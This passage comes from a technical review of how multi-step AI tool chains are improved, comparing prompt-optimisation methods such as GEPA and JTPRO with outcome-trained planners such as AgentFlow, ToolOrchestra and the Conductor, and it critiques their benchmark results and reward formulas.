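| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
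| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts it took to find the best prompts, but GEPA kept searching after that. GRPO did better on AIME, though that test has only 30 problems, with five attempts at each. GEPA's biggest leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, which are the most like a tool chain because both need several searches in a row.

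I would not read the table as a general verdict on prompts against weights, a reader might object, and the objection has some force.

GEPA received written feedback, such as the list of missing documents, while GRPO received only a number. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of feedback as well as adjusting prompts with adjusting weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and cites a study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO, though GRPO did better on some tasks. GRPO's gain of only one point on HotpotQA from 24,000 rollouts is also odd. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand, but better ones may exist.

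*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests why GEPA can fall behind reinforcement learning. GEPA makes a few large edits instead of many small steps, so it may explore less well.

Stronger models may also leave less for a prompt to fix. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain in accuracy from prompt search on frontier reasoning models. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA did raise a DeepSeek model's score on a maths test, from 85.2% to 90.8%. But the new prompt largely dealt with format. It demanded only the final answer, with exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches. That fits Melcer and colleagues' explanation. (The result comes from a single optimisation run, so another run might turn out differently.)

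### Adjusting different parts together

Either the planner's general instructions or a tool's description can lead the planner to choose the wrong tool, so rewriting single descriptions addresses only one of these causes. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends GEPA's method to edit both together. In one of its examples, the tools `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list` have nearly the same description, and the model picks the wrong one for a request about investment. JTPRO adds a line to each description, reserving the second tool for investment and markets. It also moves conventions that many tools share, such as date formats, into the general instructions.

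The next table gives the percentage of requests for which GPT-5 got every tool, input and value right.

| Test | Tools | Original | GEPA | JTPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE | 1,036 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 73.6 |
| ETID (business software) | 124 | 70.5 | 80.7 | 85.2 |
| SEAL-Tools (several calls at once) | 1,138 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 33.6 |

JTPRO beat GEPA by only seven requests out of 121 on ToolACE, but the methods ranked in the same order on all three tests. On ETID, GPT-5 already chose the right tool 94% of the time with the original text, so most of the improvement came from better inputs to the tools.

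JTPRO compares the model's calls with reference calls rather than optimising against the final result. It never runs the tools, and someone has to supply the reference calls for every training request. Ghoshal and colleagues also left out chains in which one call needs the output of another.

*Optimas* does use the final result, through the local rewards it learns for each part. To get training data for one part, the system runs up to that point, produces two different outputs, and finishes the run from each of them, several times if necessary. The output with the better average final score is the preferred one. From many such pairs, a language model learns to score the part's outputs:

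L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Here r is the local reward, x is the part's input, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse outputs, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the better output gets a clearly higher reward. Software then picks the prompt that gives this part's outputs the highest average reward. It accepts a change only if the final score also rises on a small validation set. It then updates the local rewards, because a caption that suited the old reasoner may not suit the new one.

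The experiment covered five systems, with roughly 700 to 800 runs of the whole system per method on average.

| Task | Original | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

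Of these three methods, only Optimas improved every system. But besides changing prompts, it could train some of the models, switch between models and change numerical settings, so its lead doesn't show how much local rewards help when only prompts can change.

TextGrad surprisingly lowered the HotpotQA score here, although it raised the score from 38.0% to 62.3% in Agrawal and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1 Mini. The two sets of tests used different systems and metrics. Agrawal and colleagues also gave TextGrad the same feedback about missing documents that GEPA received, which may explain much of the difference.

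### Blaming the wrong step

*Optimas* directly tests how well a language model can judge the steps of a chain. Given 20 examples to learn from, GPT-4o had to pick which of two outputs from one part would lead to the better final result. It was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the learned rewards were right 78.0% of the time. A critic usually has more information than this, because it can read the whole run and the right answer, but it still seems unwise to accept its edits without testing them.

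*TextResNet* (2026) tries to avoid blaming the wrong part by separating each part's own faults from those it inherited from earlier parts. The optimiser is instructed to ignore the inherited faults when it rewrites a prompt. This works only if the critic has sorted the faults correctly.

A task can fail for reasons unrelated to the prompts. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a system that flagged 75 of 1,581 training tasks as impossible or unreliably scored, many because the software lacked a feature or the task description was faulty. An optimiser that doesn't recognise such a task may add a rule to the prompt to fix a problem the prompt didn't cause.

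### Rules that fit only the training examples

GEPA's standard instructions tell the critic to put all "niche and domain specific factual information" into the prompt. This helps if later requests resemble the training examples, but it also makes memorising them more likely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a GEPA prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. It contained details of individual training tasks and hurt performance on new ones. *SAGE* (2026) reports a prompt of about 12,000 tokens that kept gaining rules and did poorly on the test.

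Deleting text from the prompt may remedy overfitting. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an optimiser noted that subject-specific rules helped on training problems but hurt on validation problems, and it spent the rest of its run simplifying the prompt. Melcer and colleagues' prompts did not overfit in 100 rounds, so overfitting probably depends on how a method edits the prompt.

### The bill, and when it comes due again

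GEPA's 3,936 rollouts per task would be expensive for a system like HuggingGPT. If each request takes eight calls to the language model, that is more than 31,000 calls, not counting the tools. The cost can be modest with a cheap model. Agrawal and colleagues paid $86 to run GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of the rollouts were used for validation, which later variants try to reduce. *ROMA* (2026) reports a version that needed 150 scored runs on AIME instead of 560, with a slightly better result, and the variants in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) use 20 full validations instead of 30.

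A long prompt also raises the cost of every later request. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA rewrote the prompt for a model that reviews tool calls. Scores on two parts of a tool-calling benchmark rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points, and the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

Optimised prompts keep some of their benefit when a developer replaces the language model. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The optimiser's settings may also need adjusting. GEPA's optional step of merging prompts from two versions helped GPT-4.1 Mini but hurt Qwen3-8B. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* that it could help both with the right settings. Reusing prompts on a new task is riskier, since edits that help on one benchmark often fail on another, according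 to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026).

Replacing a tool can make a rule in the optimised prompt harmful. Suppose the captioner misreads signs, so the optimiser adds a rule to ignore prices in its captions. If a developer then installs a captioner that reads signs well, the chain will still run, but it will discard correct prices until someone repeats the optimisation.

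The old captioner, meanwhile, never got any better at reading signs. Prompt optimisation, like planner-only tuning, leaves the tools as they are.

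## What is gained by training the planner on final outcomes?

Prompt optimisation changes the text given to a planner. Training on final outcomes instead changes the planner's weights, using the score-function gradient to make a choice more likely if it led to a right answer. Since this requires access to the weights, most of the planners in this section are small open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, even when their tools include GPT-5.

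### AgentFlow's four modules

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, built AgentFlow, a system much like OctoTools (Pan Lu worked on both). It has a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator, which share a memory. At turn t the planner chooses an action:

aᵗ ~ π_θ(aᵗ | q, K, Mᵗ)

q is the question, K is the set of tools and Mᵗ is the memory so far. The action consists of a sub-goal, a tool and whatever the tool needs from the memory. The executor runs the tool, then the verifier checks the result and whether the memory holds enough to answer the question. If it does, the generator writes the answer. If not, software adds a short record of the turn to the memory and the planner takes another turn.

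All four modules are copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, but training changes only the planner's copy. The tools are Google search, Wikipedia search, a program that summarises a web page, a Python coder, and Qwen itself for steps that need no other tool.

Li and colleagues trained the planner on a mix of search questions and maths problems. For each question, the whole system ran eight times, with at most three turns per run, and GPT-4o judged whether each final answer was right. The planner therefore learned from the situations, good and bad, that its own choices led to.

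### One score for every step

The training method, Flow-GRPO, gives every action in a rollout the same reward:

r = R(aᵗ) = R̄(o, q, y*) for every turn t

where o is the system's answer, y* is the correct one, and R̄ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It then compares the rollouts for the same question. The advantage of every action in rollout i is

Aᵢ = (R̄ᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

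Suppose three of the eight rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48 (dividing by 8, not 7), so every action in the three successful rollouts gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ +1.29, and every action in the five failures gets about −0.77. If only one rollout succeeded, its actions would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the rewards are identical and the planner learns nothing from that question.

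Training then raises or lowers the probability of each token in an action according to the advantage. To prevent large jumps, the quantity it maximises for each token is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. With ε at 0.2, for instance, there is no further benefit in raising a good token's probability once it has gone up by 20%. A small penalty also keeps the planner close to the original model.

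Useless steps in a successful rollout also get positive credit. If the planner searches Wikipedia, finds nothing relevant, and then has Python calculate the right answer, both actions get +1.29. In another rollout, a sensible search finds the right page but the generator misreads it, and the search gets −0.77. These errors partly cancel over many questions, as they do with other simple methods of credit assignment. Li and colleagues prove that their objective for a whole rollout is equivalent to an average of objectives for single turns. This simplifies training but doesn't make the credit more accurate, because each turn still gets the score of its entire rollout.

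### A stronger planner or a trained one

Li and colleagues kept the other three modules fixed and compared four planners. They averaged each planner's scores over six benchmarks, which cover search questions, competition maths and GAIA, whose questions for AI assistants often require several tools.

| Planner | Average score (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen | 38.5 | – |
| GPT-4o, frozen | 44.3 | +5.8 |
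| Qwen2.5-7B, imitating GPT-4o | 19.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with Flow-GRPO | 55.7 | +17.2 |

Training a small planner helped about three times as much as replacing it with GPT-4o, a far larger model. One reason may be that the small planner was trained with the 7-billion-parameter executor that carried out its plans, whereas GPT-4o had not learned what that executor could handle. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, training cut the share of the planner's calls that went to Google from 66.2% to 10.9% and raised the share that went to Wikipedia from zero to 59.8%. The trained planner was also better at abandoning an approach that wasn't working. In one example, it tried a new method after two failed attempts, whereas the untrained planner kept repeating the same error.

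The comparison slightly favours the trained planner, though. It was trained on search questions and maths problems, which make up most of the test, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. A GPT-4o planner with an optimised prompt would have been a stronger baseline. Some of the gain may also have little to do with tools. The planner can write up to 2,048 tokens per action, so after training on maths it may solve part of a problem itself and pass that on to the tool. The scores would fit this, since training added about 20 points in maths and 10 on search questions.

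The strangest result is that Qwen scored far lower as the planner after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on GPT-4o's runs. This is probably because Qwen copies GPT-4o imperfectly, and the runs contain only situations that GPT-4o got into. Once Qwen makes a mistake that GPT-4o wouldn't have made, it has no example of what to do next, and its later choices get worse. Unless Li and colleagues removed the failed runs, Qwen was also copying plans that hadn't worked, but that can't be the main cause, because a perfect copy of GPT-4o would still have scored 44.3%.

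### Does imitation always fail?

Training the planner on final outcomes worked well in *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, HALO, solves planning problems, such as moving stacked blocks into a given order, by translating them into a formal language called PDDL. Ordinary software can then search for a solution, and a validator can check with certainty whether the solution reaches the goal. The translation usually contains mistakes, so the planner repeatedly picks one of 21 repair tools, such as one that fixes syntax errors or one that removes duplicate actions.

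Mangannavar and colleagues first prompted GPT-5-mini to act as the planner and kept only the runs that ended in a valid solution. They expanded about 200 such runs into around 5,000 by rephrasing the problems and renaming objects, then trained a small model on them to predict GPT-5-mini's choice at each step. The small model matched or beat GPT-5-mini's success rate and came within three points of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger prompted planner. The planner's cost per task fell from $0.18 to $0.004.

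HALO's planner has a simpler task than AgentFlow's. It picks a number from 0 to 20 instead of writing a sub-goal, and fixed rules handle three obvious decisions, such as what to do when the solution is already valid. Mangannavar and colleagues call the choices in the retained runs "demonstrably correct", which is an overstatement. A valid final solution proves that the run as a whole worked, but a run that included a pointless repair would pass the same check. This is the lucky-rollout problem again, although a language model's ratings of the individual steps removed some of the bad examples.

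Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a second success, on a broader set of tasks, in *Uno-Orchestra*. Their planner has 7 billion weights. It splits a question into subtasks and picks a language model and a type of action for each one, but it can answer simple questions directly. They first trained it to imitate 61,201 runs by a stronger planner, all with verified answers, and then trained it on outcomes, using 2,976 questions that the stronger planner had failed to solve. The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks.

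| Stage of training | Score (%) | Cost per question ($) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 0.179 |
| Imitation of verified runs | 61.3 | 0.169 |
| Reward for the final outcome | 74.5 | 0.161 |
| Rollouts that branch | 76.0 | 0.171 |
| Separate credit for each turn | 77.0 | 0.101 |

Imitation and the outcome reward each added 13.2 points. Imitation came first, and the outcome reward might have added less if the planner hadn't already learned to write workable plans.

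But verified examples aren't always enough. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on correct sequences of calls to a travel-booking service. One model's score fell slightly, from 34.4% to 32.6% or 31.7%, depending on the number of examples. The other started at 13.4% and stayed between 11.5% and 13.5%. The examples came from just over 100 templates, with three or ten per template, and the fine-tuned models chose the wrong function more often when a request had unfamiliar wording. Cui and colleagues used a far larger and more varied set of examples, from 38 public datasets.

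So imitation can work if the runs are verified and either they are highly varied or the planner has few options to choose from. ReAct reported a similar success in 2022 with 3,000 correct runs. The 19-point drop in AgentFlow reflects that particular attempt more than imitation in general.

### Adding cost and preference to the reward

Rewarding a planner only for right answers does not discourage it from using expensive tools. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, therefore includes cost, time and the user's preferences in the reward. Its planner is a version of Qwen3-8B. The planner's tools include web search, local search, a code interpreter and other language models, some much stronger than the planner.

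The reward for rollout τ is

R(τ) = M(τ) · P if the answer is right, and 0 otherwise

M(τ) lists the number of calls to each tool, whether the answer is right, the cost and the time. Software rescales each measurement to run from 0 to 1 across the rollouts for the same question, giving higher values to lower cost and shorter time. P is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that express what the user wants.

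Suppose a user cares only about correctness and cost, and equally about both. Of four rollouts, two give the right answer, for 10 and 30 cents, and two give a wrong one, for 5 and 20 cents. Cost is rescaled so that 5 cents scores 1, 30 cents scores 0, and 10 cents scores 0.8. A right answer earns 1 plus its cost score, so the two right answers earn 1.8 and 1.0. Both wrong answers earn 0 regardless of cost, so the planner isn't rewarded for cheap wrong answers.

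Preferences for tools work less well because M counts calls. In one of the paper's examples, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services, so P has a weight of 1 for local search and for two models that can run on the company's own server. Among rollouts with right answers, the one with the most local searches gets the highest reward, even if some of those searches were unnecessary. Weights on cost and time can offset this, but they are zero in that example.

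Su and colleagues tested the planner on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields, and they used only the ones without pictures. FRAMES has questions that need up to 15 Wikipedia articles to answer, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. Cost is the average per question on the first two benchmarks.

| Planner | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (cents) |
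|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Basic and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

The trained model, which has 8 billion weights, beat GPT-5, but GPT-5 was one of its tools, and it called GPT-5 1.6 times per task on average. A fairer measure of the training is the comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B, which had the same tools. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds. The saving is arguably more impressive than the added points. The untrained planner called GPT-5 six times per task, which was about half of all its calls.

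GPT-5's scores fell sharply when Su and colleagues added other models to its tools. On Humanity's Last Exam it did worse than with no tools. As planner, it made 5.6 calls per task to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of itself, and 2.7 to GPT-5. Su and colleagues see this as a bias towards related models. GPT-5 may also have been following instructions. In a pilot study with the same prompt template, they told the planners to get the best results at the lowest cost, and calling GPT-5-mini is a reasonable way to save money. Either way, adding capable tools to a prompted planner can make the system much worse, as also happened with some frameworks in the OctoTools tests.

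### Would it work with other tools?

During training, Su and colleagues gave the planner a random selection of tools for each question and varied the tools' prices, so that it would have to rely on their descriptions. A language model wrote these descriptions after reading how each tool had done on ten sample tasks. Su and colleagues then tested the planner with a different set of models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. It scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, down from 37.1% with the original set. It scored 73.8% on FRAMES and 48.8% on τ²-Bench.

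The trained planner's lead over untrained Qwen3-8B grew with the new set, from 6.5 points to 9.4 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 7.4 to 38.9 on FRAMES, so its lower scores don't show that its skill failed to transfer. The new set lacked GPT-5, so even a perfect planner would probably have done worse. Every other planner's scores fell as well, with untrained Qwen3-8B dropping from 30.6% to 12.6% on Humanity's Last Exam.

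The bigger lead doesn't cleanly measure transfer either. An untrained planner can do well by calling GPT-5 often, so removing GPT-5 could hurt it more. The search tools and code interpreter stayed the same, and skill in using them would help with any set of models. One of the supposedly unseen models, Gemma 3 27B, was also on the list of training tools. To measure transfer properly, Su and colleagues would have had to train a second planner on the new set and measure how far the first fell short of it.

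The planner handled a change in prices more easily. When the same tools were priced at another provider's rates, its scores stayed within half a point of the originals.

### The Conductor: a whole workflow at once

AgentFlow and ToolOrchestra choose one step at a time. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, the Conductor, that plans first, like HuggingGPT. The Conductor has 7 billion weights. For each question, it writes three lists of equal length: the instructions for each step, the model that should carry them out, and the earlier answers that model may read. A plan can have up to five steps.

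In one example, the task is to write a program that counts certain sections of a list of numbers. The Conductor prompts one model to develop an efficient method. It then prompts a second model to write the Python code and includes the first model's answer. The Conductor chooses from seven frozen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

The reward is 0 if software can't read the three lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training took 200 rounds of 256 rollouts, or 51,200 in total. At three steps per plan, the length the Conductor's plans converged to, that is about 150,000 calls to the other models. By comparison, GEPA used about 4,000 rollouts per task to optimise prompts.

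Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor under two conditions. In the limited condition, which they also used for training, they capped each model's output at 4,096 tokens and set its reasoning to the minimum available. In the full condition, they imposed almost no limits. The table compares the Conductor with whichever of its models did best alone.

| Test | Best model, limited (%) | Conductor, limited (%) | Best model, full (%) | Conductor, full (%) |
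|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 46.7 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 93.3 |

The Conductor scored higher in every comparison, but its lead shrank a lot when the models could reason at length. On AIME it fell from 20 points to 2.5, less than one of the test's 30 problems. The comparison in the full condition is stricter, because Nielsen and colleagues used the highest score they could find for each single model. The Conductor probably helped more under the limits because its plans, in which one model devises a method and another checks the result, made up for some of the reasoning that the limits prevented. But length alone doesn't explain the scores under the limits, since allowing GPT-5 five times as many tokens raised its LiveCodeBench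 score only from 57.5% to 58.4%.

The Conductor learns, among other things, how to write prompts. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller version with 3 billion weights, and it learned to choose each model about as often as the larger version did. The larger version still scored higher, apparently because it wrote better instructions.

The Conductor was trained further on random subsets of the seven models so that it could work with fewer. With only the open models available, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the limited conditions. This tests whether the Conductor can cope with losing tools, but not whether it can use new ones, because all the models had been in the original set.

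A plan written in advance can't respond to a bad result, so Nielsen and colleagues also let the Conductor read the outcome of its first plan and write another. This raised its average on three tests from 61.9% to 63.0%. Most of the gain was on a programming benchmark where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, and the second plans relied more on Claude and Gemini.

### Comparing decisions that share a past

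Unlike these three methods, *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is meant to identify which decision made the difference. Its planner sets an intermediate goal (a "milestone"), writes a small plan for it with some steps in parallel, and reads the results before setting the next goal. *E3-ORCH* trains the planner with branching rollouts.

Suppose the planner has to find the population of an island group and has already identified the group. Its next plan searches a travel site, and the final answer is wrong. Software returns to the point just before that plan, keeps the earlier steps, and has the planner write another plan, from which the system finishes the run. If the new run reaches the right answer, the earlier steps can't explain the difference, because both runs share them. Ordinary rollouts lack this direct comparison, though chance in the later steps can still make it misleading.

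To allow for chance, the reward for a decision depends on how many runs continued from it (n) and how many of those succeeded (k). It is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n runs:

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function from statistics. With four runs, the reward is 0.5 for no successes, 0.92 for two and nearly 1 for four. A single run that succeeds earns 0.83, because one success could be luck. This has an odd consequence. A decision that worked in two runs out of four gets more than one that worked in its only run, although the second may well be better. The formula measures the evidence that a decision is better than hopeless, which isn't quite the same as how good it is.

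The planner also receives rewards for decisions that cost less than the alternatives and for plans that software can run. It is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, and the models that carry out its plans are frozen.

When Liu and colleagues replaced branching with ordinary rollouts, scores fell from 52.3% to 48.8% in maths, from 66.5% to 62.3% on simulated household chores and shopping, and from 14.2% to 10.0% on research questions. The system also used more tokens. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, branching and separate credit for each turn together added only 2.5 points. Their version of turn-level credit consists largely of small bonuses for things such as a valid plan, so it is a weaker test of the idea, but it cut the cost per question by 41%. Better credit assignment therefore seems to add a few points and save some money, while the basic step of rewarding final outcomes is worth more.

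Liu and colleagues also retrained AgentFlow for comparison, and E3-Orch beat it by 1.2 to 5.4 points on every test with Qwen as the executor. But AgentFlow scored only 16.2% on GAIA in their experiments, against 33.1% in Li and colleagues' own paper. The two groups used different tools and training questions, and Li and colleagues tested only on GAIA's text questions. The gap between the two AgentFlow scores is several times as large as the difference between the methods, which is a good reason not to compare scores across papers.

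### Partial credit for partly right chains

A planner trained on outcome rewards learns little from hard tasks. If it succeeds on 2% of its attempts and makes eight attempts at each question, all eight will fail on 85% of questions, and it will learn nothing from those. Cheng and colleagues address this by giving credit for partly correct chains.

Their reward has two halves:

R = ½ R_atomic + ½ R_orch

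R_atomic scores each call separately. A call gets some credit for the right function, more for the right kinds of input, more for the exact values, and the rest if it runs without an error. R_orch is the share of required steps that the model took after the steps they depend on. Suppose a request needs the ID of a city, then a hotel search with that ID, then the details of a room. A model that searches for hotels before it has the ID gets order credit for the other two steps but not for the search, so R_orch is 2/3, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would be 0.

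For training, Cheng and colleagues stored more than 100,000 real responses from Booking.com, so that the same call always returned the same result. With both halves of the reward, Qwen3-8B completed 52.1% of the turns in its tasks, up from 37.5%. With R_orch alone it stayed at 37.5%, and with R_atomic alone it fell to 32.2%. The model appears to have been trained and tested on the same 100 requests, so these figures show that it can learn from the reward, but not how well it would handle new requests. The experiment also lacked the obvious comparison with an all-or-nothing reward.

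Results on new requests were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.4% to 25.8%, but Qwen3-8B improved only from 34.4% to 36.4%, and it dropped to 30.2% when trained on more examples per template. Training also helped somewhat with very different tools, raising Qwen3-8B's score on a benchmark of web search tasks from 3.5% to 10.5%.

To give partial credit, somebody has to supply the correct sequence of tool calls for every training request, and a model that finds another valid route to the answer loses points. An outcome reward requires only the correct answer, so any route that reaches it earns the reward.

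### How much of the system learns

Su and colleagues describe their planner as "trained end-to-end", and Nielsen and colleagues write of "end-to-end reward maximization". Both groups tune only the planner and leave the tools unchanged, which is the loosest of the three meanings of "end-to-end". AgentFlow, E3-Orch and the later stages of Uno-Orchestra do the same.

The Conductor gets closest to joint tuning. It writes new instructions for the other models on every question, so training on the final outcome also shapes the prompts those models receive, though not their weights. Uno-Orchestra combines splitting up a task and assigning the parts, which many systems separate, but only within a single planner.

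Two of the methods don't fully qualify even as planner-only tuning. Cheng and colleagues' reward compares calls with a reference and never scores the final answer. HALO uses the outcome only to decide which runs to copy. (The "End-to-End" in its full title refers to the route from a plain-language problem to a valid solution, and has nothing to do with how the system learns.)

Training several modules together would go further. Li and colleagues mention earlier systems that did some of this, but mostly from recorded runs, without feedback from the live system. *Optimas*, which adjusted prompts, settings and some models' weights with local rewards, and the method that trains a prompt writer and an image generator on the same preferences are better examples of joint tuning. Neither shows what joint training would add to a planner like AgentFlow's. Because AgentFlow's executor, verifier and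 generator are open models too, an experiment could compare training only the planner with training all four modules, using the same questions and the same number of rollouts. Training all four would be harder because each module would have to learn to work with others that keep changing. For example, a plan that suited the old verifier might not suit the new one.

The other modules certainly have room to improve. Liu and colleagues trained E3-Orch's planner with Qwen2.5-7B as the executor, then replaced the executor with GPT-5-mini without retraining the planner. The score on GAIA rose from 20.5% to 45.7%. Training the small executor together with the planner might have closed much of that 25-point gap or hardly any of it, depending on how much of the gap comes from knowledge the executor lacks and how much from poor cooperation with the planner.

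## Does one model trained to see, reason and call tools make such chains unnecessary?

AgentFlow's four modules are all copies of one model, so a developer could give all four jobs to a single copy. That model would examine the picture, decide when to call a tool, read the result and write the answer, and rewarding it for right answers would adjust the weights used in all these steps. The leading models of late 2026 mostly work like this. They no longer need a captioner, but they still search the web, run programs and hand work to other models. On one recent chart-reading test, tools doubled the score of one of Anthropic's best models.

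### Passing on the picture itself

Models that take in pictures usually have three parts, according to *Visual Program Distillation* (Hu, Stretcu and colleagues, 2023). An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question.

Because the encoder passes on numbers instead of words, backpropagation can run from the reasoning model back into the encoder. Developers don't have to train the encoder this way, and MM-CoT beat Chameleon on ScienceQA with its vision model frozen. The more immediate benefit is that nobody has to decide in advance which details matter. A caption of the market stall may omit the sign with the price, but a model that receives the picture at least has the sign available.

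A single model trained to do all three may still misread a sign in an image. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* judged that neither company's models were "all that good" at interpreting images.

### Training one model to search and calculate

ReAct's model alternated between written thoughts and searches because its prompt contained examples of this. *Search-R1* (2025) describes a model that learns to do this through reinforcement learning. To search, the model writes a query between two special markers. Software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues reasoning, searching again if necessary.

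*ToRL* (2025) applies the idea to programs. When the model finishes a block of code, software pauses the model, runs the code and inserts the output. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message, which the researchers expected would help it write better code next time. They started from base models, which had not been fine-tuned on worked examples, so the model had to learn for itself when code was useful.

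The score-function gradient covers this case with almost no change. Let uₜ be the text that the model writes at step t, oₜ the tool's result and hₜ everything that came before. The probability of a whole rollout is

p(u, o | x) = ∏ₜ π_θ(uₜ | x, hₜ) × T(oₜ | uₜ)

where T is the tool. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the weights θ gives

∇log p(u, o | x) = Σₜ ∇log π_θ(uₜ | x, hₜ)

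The tool's terms disappear because they don't depend on θ. Unlike the text AgentFlow's planner writes, uₜ includes the reasoning about each result and the final answer as well as the queries, so training can also correct how the model reads a page.

Search-R1 improved on its baselines by an average of 41% with one language model and 20% with another. These are relative gains, so 41% would turn 30 right answers in 100 into about 42. The baselines used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers using documents that software has retrieved for it. Each comparison kept the language model, training data and retrieval software the same, so the results are good evidence that learning to search helps. They don't show that one model is better than a chain with a trained planner, because none of the baselines was such a chain.

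*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) attributes the appeal of this approach to the difficulty of collecting good demonstrations, on which Toolformer and similar methods depend. *ReSearch* (2025) likewise uses GRPO without any examples of correct reasoning steps. Most of these early models learned to use only one tool. AutoTIR, which *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) uses as a baseline, has a search engine and a code interpreter, and learns whether to call a tool and which one.

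### Turning programs into training data

Hu and colleagues instead wanted a model that had the skills of ViperGPT's programs but did not have to run any programs when a user asked a question. To create its training data, they put each training question through four steps.

1. PaLM-2, a Google language model, reads the question and the descriptions of some vision tools, and writes five different Python programs.
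2. Software runs all five and records every call and its result. The tools are an object detector, a depth estimator, a vision model called PaLI-X for simple questions about the picture, and PaLM-2 itself for general knowledge.
3. Software discards the programs that crash or give a wrong answer. If several are right, it keeps the one to which PaLM-2 gave the highest score.
4. PaLM-2 rewrites the record of that program as an explanation in plain language, following 20 examples that the researchers wrote by hand.

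For a question about how many yellow buses are in a picture, the explanation might describe finding the buses, checking each one's colour and counting the yellow ones. If all five programs fail, the question stays in the training set with its answer but no explanation.

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned two vision models on this data, PaLI-3 with 5 billion weights and PaLI-X with 55 billion. The loss has one term for the answer and one for the explanation:

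L = Σ [ℓ(f(i, q, p), y) + ℓ(f(i, q, s), c)]

Here f is the model, i the picture, q the question, y the answer and c the explanation. p is the instruction to give a short answer, and s is the instruction to give an explanation. ℓ is the error, adjusted for length so that a one-word answer counts about as much as a long explanation.

Writing five programs instead of one raised the rate of finding a correct program by 45% on two of the datasets and by 10% on counting questions. But more attempts also let through more answers that are right only by chance. If five programs each guess independently on a yes-or-no question, there is a 97% chance that at least one is correct (1 − 0.5⁵).

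To measure what the explanations add, Hu and colleagues trained a second version of each model without them, using the same pictures, questions and answers for the same number of steps. These are some of the scores for PaLI-X.

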